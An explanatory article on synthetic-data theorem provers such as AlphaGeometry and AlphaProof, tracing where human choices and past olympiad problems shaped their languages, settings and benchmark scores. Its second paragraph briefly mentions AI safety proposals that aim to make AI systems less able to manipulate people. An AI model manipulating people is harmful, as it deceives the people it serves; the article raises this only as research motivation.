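# Synthetic-data theorem provers and the human competition problems that guide them

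## What are these provers, and where can people influence them?

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Programmers have written them since the 1950s, at first coding the search strategy by hand. Since about 2020, researchers have increasingly trained neural networks to do the search. People have written few proofs in a form that a computer can check, so several of these newer provers learn mostly from machine-generated problems and proofs. The best known are Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for plane geometry, and AlphaProof, for algebra, number theory and combinatorics. Various groups also train language models to write proofs in a language called Lean and compare them on miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school competition problems.

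A prover of this kind can train on few or no human proofs, but people still design the language it works in, pick the problems it should eventually solve, and decide which version of it to keep. "Human guidance" here means any such influence, except human-written proofs used as training examples. In AI safety, some researchers have proposed building powerful AI without a human model (any part that represents how people think, judge or behave), hoping that such a system would be less able to manipulate people. Theorem proving seems like a natural place to try this, but human guidance might still give the prover information about people.

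### Proof assistants, Lean and Mathlib

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, one whose grammar and rules are strict enough for a program to apply. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft in 2013, is the one that matters most here. A complete Lean theorem can be as short as this:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
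  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is a formal statement, a mathematical claim in a language that a proof assistant can check. It means that for any propositions P and Q, given a hypothesis h that P and Q both hold, Q and P both hold. The second line is the proof, which takes the second half of h, then the first, and combines them in that order. The word `exact` is a tactic, a small program that moves a proof forward. Longer proofs use many tactics, and after each one Lean displays what remains to be shown.

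Tactics can be elaborate and can contain bugs. The Lean Language Reference explains that this does not make the system unsound, because every tactic must produce a complete low-level proof, and a small core program, the kernel, does nothing except check such proofs. Its section *Validating a Lean Proof*, however, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and lists human error in the statement as a remaining risk even under its strictest checking procedure. If someone had typed "or" instead of "and" in the conclusion above, Lean would still accept a proof, but of a weaker theorem.

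Most proofs rely on earlier results. In Lean, these come from Mathlib, the main library of definitions and proved theorems, written largely by human volunteers. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) counted 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, many of them automatically generated, and 770 contributors. Every addition must pass review, and 28 maintainers have the final say. Their preferences shape even basic definitions. For example, Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space because they prefer the more general module, and it assigns the value zero to the integral of a non-integrable function. Anyone who states a problem with Mathlib's definitions inherits these conventions and the library's gaps. In the AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) cite limitations of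 Mathlib as their reason for leaving olympiad geometry to a different system.

### Learning from a proof checker

Synthetic data are training problems or proofs generated by a program or model rather than a person. A simple generator combines known facts at random. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, built one that composes textbook inequalities such as Cauchy–Schwarz, with separate settings for the depth of composition and the complexity of the expressions. It produced 5,600 statements without proofs. AlphaGeometry, described in Trinh, Wu and colleagues' *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), goes further by training on synthetic proofs as well as synthetic theorems. A program produces both by deriving consequences from random geometric premises.

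Another source of problems is autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into formal statements. People have written far more problems in English than in Lean. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) used a language model to translate problems for a prover to train on, where earlier work had relied on people to translate them. The AlphaProof team later turned about one million problems into some 80 million formal ones this way. Many translations are unfaithful. This would be serious in a test problem but matters less in training because, as Hubert and colleagues point out, an unfaithful translation is still a valid formal problem to prove or disprove.

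Expert iteration is the standard way to turn problems into proofs that a prover can learn from. The prover attempts problems, keeps the proofs that pass verification, and trains on them. In Polu and colleagues' version, each round runs the current model on a fixed set of statements, adds the successful searches to those from all earlier rounds, and retrains a base model on the pool to get the next model. Their base model had learned from human proofs in Mathlib, but by the ninth round machine-generated data made up more than 90% of the training set. Over the same rounds, the share of held-out Mathlib theorems the model proved in a single attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%.

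Results on their inequalities are better evidence that the loop helps by more than allowing extra attempts. Repeated attempts without retraining proved none of the most deeply composed inequalities. With retraining, the prover proved six, although the researchers had supplied example proofs only for much easier ones.

Expert iteration is still used, now on a larger scale. In *Goedel-Prover* (2025), the prover makes 16 attempts at each of 1.78 million statements per round, and *MPS-Prover* (2025) reports 26 rounds that yielded over 30,000 proved theorems. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), the prover also tries to repair its failed proofs, and the successful repairs become training data.

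Reinforcement learning from a proof checker is the more general method. The prover acts, receives a numerical reward that depends on what the checker accepts, and adjusts itself to earn more. People define that reward. AlphaProof's designers, for example, subtract one point for every tactic it applies, which trains it to favor short proofs even though Lean's kernel accepts proofs regardless of length.

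AlphaGeometry is one of very few provers that learn from no human proofs at all. AlphaProof and most Lean provers start with some human-written text or proofs, then learn from proofs they generate themselves.

Adam Marblestone, who sits on the board of the organisation that develops Lean, argued in the magazine Asterisk that automatic checking sets mathematics apart from most tasks for language models. When people have to judge the output, training can grow only as fast as the supply of judges. A checker removes that limit, but it doesn't help decide which theorems to attempt. A chess program can play against itself, so it always has an opponent of its own strength. But a prover stuck on a hard theorem, as Polu and colleagues noted, has no obvious way to get easier ones to practise on, so a person or another program has to provide them.

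### The olympiad as a target

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, first held in 1959. Over 100 countries send teams of up to six. Contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each day's three. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. According to the IMO's *What is IMO?*, markers can give partial credit.

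Participating countries propose problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and a Jury of team leaders makes the final choice. The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) require proposals to be new and unused in any other competition. A new IMO paper is therefore an unusually good test of how provers and students handle unseen problems, but only briefly, because the problems and solutions spread online soon after the contest.

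In September 2019, de Moura used a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, *IMO Grand Challenge* (2019), to announce a contest to build an AI that could win an IMO gold medal. Part of the appeal was the difficulty of IMO problems, which Daniel Selsam, another founder of the challenge, described in Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* as the hardest that smart people can be taught to solve with some reliability. The problems also require no calculus or other advanced mathematics, so a thin library is less of an obstacle. Proofs are also easier to grade than most things people write, as the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei told Scientific American, contrasting them with poetry.

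The IMO Grand Challenge tried to eliminate human grading. Under its proposed rules, the machine receives each problem as a Lean statement and must return a proof that Lean accepts. De Moura guessed in 2020 that Lean would probably score zero. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that AlphaProof and the second version of AlphaGeometry together scored 28 points, one short of gold. People had translated the problems by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported a gold-medal standard the following summer.

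### Six places where people come in

To see where people can influence a prover, suppose a programmer, Ana, builds a small one called Parity for facts about odd and even whole numbers. Ana never gives it a human proof. A generator makes random statements, Parity tries to prove them, a checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and Parity trains on the accepted proofs. Ana wants it to do well on 40 problems from a school contest.

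Ana starts with the formal language and its rules. Parity needs rules for how odd and even numbers behave under addition and multiplication, and these would be enough for most purposes. Ana adds one more rule, that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is even, because she remembers it from contests. Parity could have derived this by splitting into cases, but the rule makes that search unnecessary. The prover now includes a trick that contestants value, even though its training data contains no contest problems.

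People can also influence a prover through the source of its training problems. Ana's generator strings together random sums and products. After reading the contest, she makes squares come up more often, since contest setters seem to like them. Real teams have done this openly. Polu and colleagues formalized 327 exercises by hand to pull their models towards miniF2F, taking 302 of them from textbooks that prepare students for competitions. They checked that none of the exercises appeared in the benchmark.

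Ana also sets the order, with short expressions in the first week and long ones in the second. She could mix them all together and let Parity progress from easier problems to harder ones, as the 2022 prover did with its inequalities. She would still decide how hard the hardest problems are and how much effort to give each kind. The 2022 prover, for example, made eight attempts per round at each of 327 hand-picked exercises and one at every other statement.

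After training, she has eight saved versions of Parity, from different days and with different settings. She keeps the one that solves the most contest problems. Every machine-learning project involves a choice like this, and it is probably the easiest of the six to overlook.

People also have influence when they translate the test problems. One contest problem asks for which whole numbers n the number n² + n + 1 is odd. Parity can only prove statements, so Ana writes "for every n, n² + n + 1 is odd", which gives away the answer. Translators can also change a problem's difficulty accidentally. Polu and colleagues remark that one miniF2F problem, derived from the 1961 IMO, is much weaker than the original. Even the English wording can be uncertain. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, a collection of IMO problems in Lean, warns that online copies of the questions frequently contradict each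 other. *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, a guide to writing such statements, cautions that letting each entrant in a competition write its own could introduce bias.

Last, Ana has to decide what counts as success. She can allow Parity a minute or a day for each problem, and one attempt or a hundred. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The score depends a lot on k. On the miniF2F test problems, the best model of Polu and colleagues scored 29.6% with one attempt, 34.5% with eight and 36.6% with 64. Ana also has to decide whether to give partial credit. A human contestant can earn three points out of seven for a good idea, but a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof.

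### Learning, choosing and reporting

A contest problem can affect Parity in quite different ways, and much of the argument about these provers turns on keeping them apart.

Parity learns from a problem when an attempt at it, or a solution to it, changes the numbers inside the network. If that problem later appears in the test, the score may reflect memory. Training data is called contaminated when it contains test problems or their solutions. This can happen by accident, because large language models train on text from the web. Trinh and colleagues noted that GPT-4, the OpenAI model they compared with AlphaGeometry, may have been trained on solutions to old IMO problems, since these are public.

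Ana can also use a problem to help choose which of eight versions to keep, without training any of them on it. This can inflate the chosen version's score by luck alone. Suppose each version has an even chance of solving any given problem, independently of the others. On 20 problems, each version will average 10 correct, but the best of the eight will average about 13. On 20 new problems, that winner will average 10.

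The remedy is to split the problems before starting. Ana puts 20 into a validation set, which she uses to choose among versions, and holds back 20 as a test set, which she uses to measure the chosen version. miniF2F is split the same way, with 244 problems in each set. To report a score, Ana runs the chosen version on the test set and changes nothing afterwards. If she dislikes the result, adjusts the generator and runs the test again, she is using the test set as a second validation set.

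Searching the training data for copies of test problems can reveal contamination, but not whether a team used test scores to make choices about its prover, because those choices leave no copies in the data. Outsiders have to rely on the team's own account of how often it looked at the test score and what it changed afterwards.

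## How did past olympiad problems shape AlphaGeometry and AlphaGeometry2?

AlphaGeometry combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine, which doesn't learn, derives new facts from given ones by fixed rules and writes most of each proof. When it can't reach the goal, the language model suggests an auxiliary construction, which is an extra point, line or circle that may make the proof possible. The engine then runs again on the enlarged diagram, and the two alternate until they reach the goal or a limit on the number of rounds.

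The language model in the first AlphaGeometry was trained only on machine-generated theorems, but past olympiad problems could still have affected the system's formal language, rules and settings. The signs of this are fairly weak in the first system but strong in AlphaGeometry2, whose developers describe most of them openly.

### Making theorems from random diagrams

The three altitudes of a triangle meet at one point. In AlphaGeometry's language, a person can state this theorem in one line:

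```
a b c = triangle a b c; h = on_tline h b a c, on_tline h c a b ? perp a h b c
```

The line defines a triangle ABC and a point H on two of its altitudes, the one through B perpendicular to AC and the one through C perpendicular to AB. The goal, given after the question mark, is to prove that AH is perpendicular to BC, which means that H also lies on the third altitude.

The program that Trinh and colleagues wrote to generate training data starts with a diagram, whereas a mathematician would start with this theorem and look for a proof. The program picks construction actions at random from a fixed list and adds one object at a time, which keeps the premises from contradicting each other. The team generated nearly a billion sets of premises this way. One set might consist of the triangle, the point H, and the points D and E where the two altitudes through H meet the sides AC and AB.

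The symbolic engine then derives everything it can from the diagram. One part applies geometric rules, such as the rule that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. The other part does algebra, treating the direction of each line as an unknown so that an equality between angles becomes a linear equation. Taking logarithms makes equations between length ratios linear too. For instance, from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, the engine derives b = d, because 2b and 2d both equal a + c. The two parts exchange new facts until neither can derive any more.

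One of the derived facts in the example is that AH is perpendicular to BC. A traceback procedure follows the derivation backwards from this fact and keeps only the premises and steps that the proof needs. The program also leaves out every combination of the extra points in turn and reruns the engine to check whether the proof still works. The same clean-up runs after AlphaGeometry solves a test problem. For IMO 2004 Problem 1, this clean-up revealed a premise in the translated problem that the proof did not need.

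The clean-up keeps D and E because the proof uses them. But they don't appear in the conclusion, and A, B, C and H can be constructed without them. The program therefore moves them from the premises into the proof as auxiliary constructions, so points that happened to be in the random diagram become steps that a prover would have to think of. A language model that learns to write these proofs also learns to add useful points without human demonstrations.

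The notes that DeepMind published with the code, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, show the trained system proving this same theorem. The engine fails on its own, so the language model suggests two constructions and gives the higher score to the point where AC meets BH. With that point added, the engine finishes the proof.

Trinh and colleagues ran the generator on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and got about 500 million examples. After they put each example into a standard form and removed duplicates, 100 million remained, of which 9 million contained at least one auxiliary construction. The longest proof had 247 steps, but only about 0.05% of the proofs were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof of a test problem. The team trained the language model first on all 100 million examples and then on only the 9 million with auxiliary constructions.

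### What people supplied

The geometric rules came from a list that Chou, Gao and Zhang published in 2000. The same line of research had produced 18 hand-written heuristics for adding points, but Trinh and colleagues used these only in a program they built for comparison. They added the algebraic half of the engine themselves because many olympiad proofs need long chains of equal angles, ratios and distances. General knowledge of olympiads therefore did shape the engine. Adding algebra doubled the number of test problems the engine could solve without the language model, from 7 to 14.

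People also wrote the list of construction actions, so the random diagrams partly reflect human choices. One action creates an excentre, the centre of a circle that touches one side of a triangle and the extensions of the other two. This lets the program produce an excentre in a single step, whereas placing points at random would almost never produce one.

Trinh and colleagues attribute the generator's rediscovery of well-known theorems to such composite actions. In the synthetic data, they found nearly 20 problems from an existing collection, mostly of moderate difficulty, that nobody had put there. The list of actions evidently reflects some human sense of which points are worth studying. It doesn't fully reproduce human taste, however, since most of the synthetic theorems lacked the symmetry that people tend to like.

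AlphaGeometry's language is adapted from the one in an older program, JGEX. Trinh and colleagues describe their version as sufficient for IMO-AG-30, their test set of 30 translated olympiad problems. They built that set from the problems the language could express, about 75% of the IMO geometry problems since 2000, excluding combinatorial geometry. The language was therefore bound to be sufficient for the set, so its sufficiency is poor evidence of whether they designed the language around the test or the test around the language.

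Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), an outside team that rebuilt AlphaGeometry as *Newclid*, made the stronger claim that AlphaGeometry "overfits" on olympiad geometry compared with plane geometry in general. It couldn't use the Pythagorean theorem or find the third angle of a triangle from the other two. They thought it inconceivable that a human contestant at IMO level would have such gaps.

The gaps are real, but they don't show that anyone fitted the system to the test problems. Sicca and colleagues found unfinished traces of the missing features in the code, and suspected that the developers had meant to include them and then given up. A team would leave gaps like these if it stopped work once its language covered enough olympiad problems, or if it ran out of time.

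Sicca and colleagues also showed that the human contribution is hard to list completely. AlphaGeometry comes with one text file of definitions and another of rules, but they found further rules in the program code, such as one linking perpendicular lines to 90° angles, and hidden checks on whether two triangles run in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise.

They also found that the engine lacked two basic facts about circles. One is that all points on a circle are equally far from its centre. They discovered the need for the other while studying IMO 2008 Problem 1, which AlphaGeometry had not fully solved. With both facts and four extra points chosen by hand, their version proved it. The repair was sensible, but it meant they had taken a rule from a test problem, even though they had complained of overfitting themselves.

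### Choosing and translating the 30 test problems

Sicca and colleagues count 27 distinct contest problems in IMO-AG-30, dating from 2000 to 2022. The translators split three of them in two. IMO 2008 Problem 1, for example, is to prove that six points lie on one circle. The translators turned it into two problems with four points each, and a person still has to notice that the remaining cases follow by symmetry. AlphaGeometry proved one of the two halves, so one of its 25 successes comes from a contest problem that it had not solved.

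Translators can also make a problem easier by adding points. The language describes everything through points, so defining a circle usually requires naming its centre. The original IMO 2000 Problem 1 involves two intersecting circles and doesn't mention their centres, but the translation includes both centres among its first points. The engine solves this version without any auxiliary construction, and already having the centres may have helped.

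Other choices worked against AlphaGeometry. The language cannot state that a point lies inside a triangle or between two other points. When translating IMO 2008 Problem 6, the team fixed the coordinates of four points, some to 16 decimal places, to give the engine a suitable diagram. But the engine's rules apply equally to other diagrams in which the same premises hold and the conclusion is false. Sicca and colleagues concluded that no valid proof of this problem or of IMO 2021 Problem 3 was possible in the system. Trinh and colleagues kept both problems in the set, and AlphaGeometry solved neither.

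The set is also small and fairly easy by olympiad standards. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2026) placed 21 of the 30 problems in the lowest of five difficulty bands. They reported an error in AlphaGeometry's published proof of another of the problems, IMO 2020 Problem 1.

### Did the first team tune on its test problems?

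Trinh and colleagues give three reasons to think that IMO-AG-30 had little effect on the first AlphaGeometry. They used no human-designed problems as starting points for the synthetic data. They looked for the 30 test problems among the 100 million synthetic examples and found none. They also did not tune any hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, and instead used either large round numbers or the defaults of their software library.

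The search for copies could only have found theorems that matched a test problem once both were in standard form, so it could have missed a close variant. But the generator had no access to human problems, so a close variant would have been a coincidence, not a leak. The lack of human seeds is therefore stronger evidence against a leak than the search is.

The statement about hyperparameters concerns the training of the language model. The team also had to choose how widely to search for each proof. AlphaGeometry kept the 512 most promising partial attempts at every step (the beam size) and searched up to 16 steps deep. The model made 32 suggestions at a time because that was the most that would fit in a processor's memory. When the team cut the beam size to eight, or the depth to two, the score fell from 25 to 21. The team could have known without test scores that more search tends to help,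 so their choice of large values is not very suspicious.

The two-stage training is more likely to have been tuned to the test problems without anyone noticing. The system solved 21 problems without the first stage and 23 without the second. The team made these comparisons on the same 30 problems used for the headline score, and it describes no separate validation set. The paper doesn't make clear whether the team ran them before settling on the final design. If it did, the test problems helped to choose that design; otherwise, the comparisons only help to explain the result. Even in the first case, the chosen design solved two more problems than the next best option.

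### A language that follows the problems

With AlphaGeometry2, past problems clearly came first and the language followed. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, began from the kinds of olympiad problem that the old language could not handle, and extended it to include most of them. The basic statements of the language are called predicates. The old version had nine, for relations such as "these three points lie on a line". The main additions were these:

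| Addition | What a translator can now state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates for unknown values | "Find this angle" or "find this ratio" | IMO 2009 Problem 4 |
| Predicates for linear equations | Sums and differences of angles or lengths | IMO 2024 Problem 4 |
| A placeholder for fixed objects | What stays fixed while something else moves | A moving line always passes through one fixed point |
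| Three or more conditions on a point | Diagrams with no simple step-by-step construction | I is the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle, and IA = 2IB |
| A predicate for overlapping points | Two points with different definitions coincide | The intersection of two lines is also a point on a given circle |

Chervonyi and colleagues reported that coverage of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 rose from 66% to 88%. The remaining problems involve inequalities, three-dimensional figures, non-linear equations or an unspecified number of points. The team wrote several pages of rules for inequalities but left them out of the system.

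The team's translations of the 2000–2024 problems form a set of 50, IMO-AG-50. The old language covered 33 of them and the new one covers 44. AlphaGeometry solved 27 and AlphaGeometry2 solved 42. Even if AlphaGeometry2 solved all 33 problems that the old language could express, its other nine solutions required the new language. So at least nine of the 15 additional solutions depended on people extending the language to fit past problems.

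The extension also changed what the language model learned, because the data generator uses the same language. To produce theorems about movement, the generator now records which other points each point's position depends on. If the engine proves that A, B and C lie on a line, and A can move without affecting B or C, the generator can produce a theorem that A moves along a fixed line. It recognises 17 such situations and produces 11 types of statement. The generator makes these theorems because contests contain problems of this kind, though none of the theorems comes from a contest.

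The team also enlarged and rebalanced the training data. The random diagrams were twice as large, and some proofs were ten times as long. About half of the examples included auxiliary constructions, up from 9%. The new training set had around 300 million theorems.

AlphaGeometry2's engine also gained a technique that human solvers use. Suppose two lines cross at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a certain circle. It can be easier to start with a point X′ where one of the lines meets the circle, prove that X′ also lies on the other line, and conclude that X and X′ are the same point. The old engine couldn't make this argument because it did not allow two names for one point. Sicca and colleagues had noticed that AlphaGeometry failed IMO 2011 Problem 6, and that the solution in the official shortlist uses this technique. AlphaGeometry2 allows the argument and solved the problem. Chervonyi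 and colleagues call the technique crucial for hard problems but don't mention whether this problem prompted them to add it.

### Choosing settings on the same 50 problems

During training, Chervonyi and colleagues tracked how well their language models predicted the text of proofs in two synthetic sets and a third set, "imo eval", which consisted of proofs of IMO problems from 2000 to 2024 that AlphaGeometry had already solved. The models did not train on the IMO proofs, but the team could use them to see whether a larger model or a longer training run improved the predictions. Among the three model sizes compared, larger models did better on the IMO proofs, as they did on the training data and one of the synthetic sets.

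The team treated this only as a rough guide, since a problem can have several good proofs and a model may predict one of them badly. Its main measure was the share of IMO problems that the whole system solved. The team was already using this measure before the 2024 contest, when AlphaGeometry2 could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, according to Google DeepMind.

The team used the 50 problems to choose AlphaGeometry2's search settings. Starting from a beam size of 512, a depth of four and 32 suggestions per step, it changed one number at a time and counted how many problems a single search solved. The highest count was 38, and the best combination had a beam size of 128 with the other two numbers unchanged. Larger beams and more suggestions did not raise the score, so the chosen values look more like a sensible point to stop using more computing power than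 a lucky pick.

Past problems also guided the choice of temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's suggestions are. When the model always gave its most likely suggestion and there was no further search, the system solved two of the 26 problems that needed auxiliary constructions. With 32 varied suggestions, it solved nine. Lower temperatures produced too many repeats, and higher ones produced more suggestions that broke the rules of the language.

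Some of the comparisons affected the project's direction as well as its settings. The team tried different ways of dividing text into the units that a language model reads, and it translated all its synthetic data from the geometry language into English. Neither change affected the score on past IMO problems. The team concluded that it could start from a Gemini model, one of Google's general language models, that had already trained on mathematics in ordinary language, so the olympiad results led directly to a new kind of component. The team also trained models that took the diagram as an image. These brought no improvement alone but helped in combination with other models.

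The final system uses several models to run several kinds of search in parallel, and the searches share any facts they prove about the original problem. This version solved 42 of the 50 problems, or 84%. The two it attempted and failed, IMO 2018 Problem 6 and IMO 2023 Problem 6, require advanced techniques that the engine did not include.

Some decisions did not depend on past problems. For example, the team set the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, using general formulas that relate it to model size. But the 50 problems served as both validation and test set for much of the system. The 84% therefore measures performance on problems the developers had used to design the language, compare models and choose search settings, and does not estimate how the system would do on problems that had not influenced those choices.

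### What random diagrams rule out

Chervonyi and colleagues write that their use of random diagrams "eliminates the risk of data contamination". They contrast this with TongGeometry, a rival system whose developers used existing problems to guide data generation. The claim is convincing for the synthetic theorems, because a generator that never receives a human problem can reproduce one only by chance.

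But some of the models in AlphaGeometry2 had other training data. The team took a Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters, already trained on public mathematics datasets, and trained it further on the synthetic theorems. Those datasets may well include solutions to old IMO problems, a concern Trinh and colleagues also had about GPT-4.

The effect on the headline score was probably small. On the 50 problems, the pre-trained model alone did no better than a model of the same size trained only on synthetic data. It helped by suggesting slightly different points, which aided the other models through shared facts. A single search with what the team calls the "AG1 setup", apparently a model trained from scratch on the geometry language, solved 38 problems. The full system solved 42, so about four could depend on the pre-trained model, and some of those must be due to the system's other additions.

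The claim also doesn't cover the choice of predicates or search settings. Old problems can influence those choices even when the diagrams are random, and the team doesn't suggest otherwise.

### IMO 2024 Problem 4

The geometry problem at the 2024 IMO, which the developers had not seen before, shows several of these influences. In triangle ABC, AB is the shortest side, BC is the longest, and I is the centre of the inscribed circle. X and Y are points on BC such that the line through X parallel to AC and the line through Y parallel to AB both touch this circle. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The task is to prove that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

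Chervonyi and colleagues cite this problem as an example of the linear equations the old language could not express. That language had a predicate for two equal angles but none for a sum of angles. The new language can state that any weighted sum of line directions equals a given constant.

A translator could have rearranged this goal to fit the old language. If d(IK) is the direction of the line IK, then ∠KIL is d(IL) − d(IK) and ∠YPX is d(PX) − d(PY). The engine treats directions that differ by 180° as the same, so the goal amounts to d(IL) − d(IK) = d(PY) − d(PX). The old language could express this equality between two directed angles, so the new predicate saved the translator a clever step here but was not necessary.

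Most of the wider language was in place before the contest. The old version could express only 66% of past problems, so the team had to extend it to reach 83%. The team could then use the predicates it had designed for those problems on a new one.

The problem is awkward because midpoints have little connection to the centre of the inscribed circle. Chervonyi and colleagues expect a typical contestant to use trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry2 instead added one point, E, on the line BI, with ∠AEB = 90°. L is the midpoint of AB, the longest side of the right-angled triangle AEB, so it is equally far from A, B and E. This connects L to the line BI, and so to I.

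The new point creates two pairs of similar triangles, ABE with YBI and ALE with IPC. By comparing the ratios of their sides, the engine could show that triangle AKI is similar to BPY and ALI is similar to CPX, so ∠AIK = ∠BYP and ∠AIL = ∠CXP. ∠AIK and ∠AIL add up to ∠KIL, and ∠BYP and ∠CXP are the angles at Y and X in triangle XYP. The third angle of that triangle is ∠YPX, so ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGeometry2 found its solution within 19 seconds of receiving the formal problem, not counting the manual translation. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, gave the solution full marks. The problem then became part of IMO-AG-50, the set on which the team reports its results.

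Chervonyi and colleagues later automated much of the translation. They wrote several dozen translations by hand and gave them to a Gemini model as examples. The model correctly translated 33 of the 44 IMO problems that the language can express. At the 2025 IMO, the automated system went from the English text of the geometry problem to a solution in 20 seconds.

### Thirty problems from the shortlist

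Chervonyi and colleagues also tested AlphaGeometry2 on shortlisted problems that had never appeared at the IMO. Each year's shortlist orders the problems in each subject roughly by difficulty. The team took 29 geometry problems from the hard end of the lists for 2002 to 2022, keeping only ones that AlphaGeometry2's formal language could express. They translated these into 30 formal problems, and the full system solved 20 of them.

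AlphaGeometry2 solved 67% of the shortlist problems and 95% of the 44 IMO problems that the language can express. Those 44 are the natural comparison because the team had already excluded inexpressible problems from the shortlist set. Tuning the system on the IMO problems could explain some of the difference, but the team deliberately chose hard shortlist problems, so the score would probably have fallen even without tuning. The test cannot separate the two causes, and the pre-trained model's data might also have included public solutions to these problems.

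AlphaGeometry2's proof of problem G7 from the 2009 shortlist is hard to explain as a copy of a human solution. In the problem, I is the centre of the inscribed circle of triangle ABC. The centres of the inscribed circles of triangles BIC, CIA and AIB form an equilateral triangle, and the task is to prove that ABC is equilateral too. The only solutions known to Chervonyi and colleagues relied on calculation or on a proof by contradiction using inequalities. AlphaGeometry2 has tools for neither, so they expected it to fail. It added 13 points, most of them centres of circles that a person would have little reason to draw, and proved the result using only angles and ratios.

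## Does the geometry benchmark show what the learned model adds?

AlphaGeometry2's strange auxiliary points alone don't show how much of the system's ability comes from the language model. Testing that would require keeping the symbolic engine, the problems and the computing time the same, and changing only the source of the points. Researchers have made many comparisons on IMO-AG-30, the set of 30 translated olympiad problems, but few hold everything else fixed.

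### The original comparison

Trinh and colleagues published these scores with the first AlphaGeometry:

| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Gröbner bases (algebraic) | 4 |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Geometric rules with human-designed heuristics | 9 |
| Wu's method (algebraic) | 10 |
| Rules plus algebra (AlphaGeometry's engine) | 14 |
| The engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
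| The engine, with human-designed heuristics suggesting points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The language model added 11 problems to the 14 that the engine solved alone. But the engine alone never adds a point, so any source of useful points would improve on it. A better control is the version with human-designed heuristics, which uses the 18 older templates, such as "if OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, extend AO by its own length beyond O". Trinh and colleagues ran it on 250 parallel processes for an hour and a half, to match AlphaGeometry's computing power. The engine still solved seven more problems with the learned suggestions than with the heuristics. GPT-4's suggestions added only one problem to the engine's 14, so a general language model of that time was no substitute for training on geometry.

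The team did not report a version that added points at random, and this omission later turned out to matter.

### Solving by algebra

Wu's method, which Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978, needs no auxiliary points. It gives every point coordinates and turns the premises and the conclusion into polynomial equations. For example, to prove that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle, it can place the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third point at (x, y). The premise that the third point lies on the circle becomes x² + y² − 1 = 0. The conclusion that the lines from it to the ends of the diameter are perpendicular becomes (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0, which is the same equation. In harder problems, the method arranges the premises so that each equation introduces one new unknown, then divides the conclusion by each of them in turn. A remainder of zero proves the theorem, except in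 degenerate cases that the method identifies. The proof means little to a human reader, and the polynomials can grow until the computer runs out of memory.

In theory, Wu's method can decide every problem in IMO-AG-30, so its score depends on the software and the hardware. Trinh and colleagues allowed it 48 hours per problem, and it solved 10. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues ran it on a laptop with a five-minute limit, and it solved 15, although they could translate only 26 of the problems (*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, 2024). It solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each. Extra time can't explain the higher score, so the translations or the software probably do.

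Sinha and colleagues then combined methods, counting a problem as solved if either method solved it. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, without the language model, together solved 21 problems. Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry together solved 27.

AlphaGeometry solved 11 problems that its engine could not solve alone, but Wu's method solved five of those. Only six of the 30 problems therefore needed the language model once Wu's method was available. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had failed. One was IMO 2021 Problem 3, which has no valid proof in AlphaGeometry's system, so a better language model would not have helped.

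### Adding points without a neural network

HAGeo, which Duan and colleagues first released in December 2025, replaces the language model with a calculation. Engines of this kind already keep a numerical drawing of the diagram, for instance to check that three points do not lie on one line. HAGeo uses the same numbers to search for coincidences. For example, in any triangle, the midpoint between a corner and the meeting point of the altitudes lies on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides. HAGeo can detect this from the coordinates, without a proof, and propose the midpoint as an auxiliary point. It also searches for places where three or more lines or circles meet, and for reflections and feet of perpendiculars that lie on an existing line or circle. It adds some random constructions as well.

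Each HAGeo attempt adds points in six rounds, choosing at random among the candidates, and then runs the engine. On IMO-AG-30, HAGeo made up to 4,096 attempts per problem on a 64-core machine without a graphics processor, with a 90-minute time limit. It solved 28 of the 30 problems, while the engine alone solved 15. An IMO gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs.

With purely random points, the same engine solved 25 problems, matching AlphaGeometry's published score. (Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with 24 because they found one of its proofs faulty.) The random-point result is the most serious challenge to the original comparison, since choosing points at random requires hardly any insight beyond a list of possible constructions.

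But the two engines differ. HAGeo's averaged 1.75 seconds per problem and AlphaGeometry's 42.77, so HAGeo could test far more sets of points in the same time. HAGeo's engine also allows two names for one point, which the first AlphaGeometry's did not. Random points did as well as learned points, but with a faster engine, which leaves open how the two would compare on the same engine.

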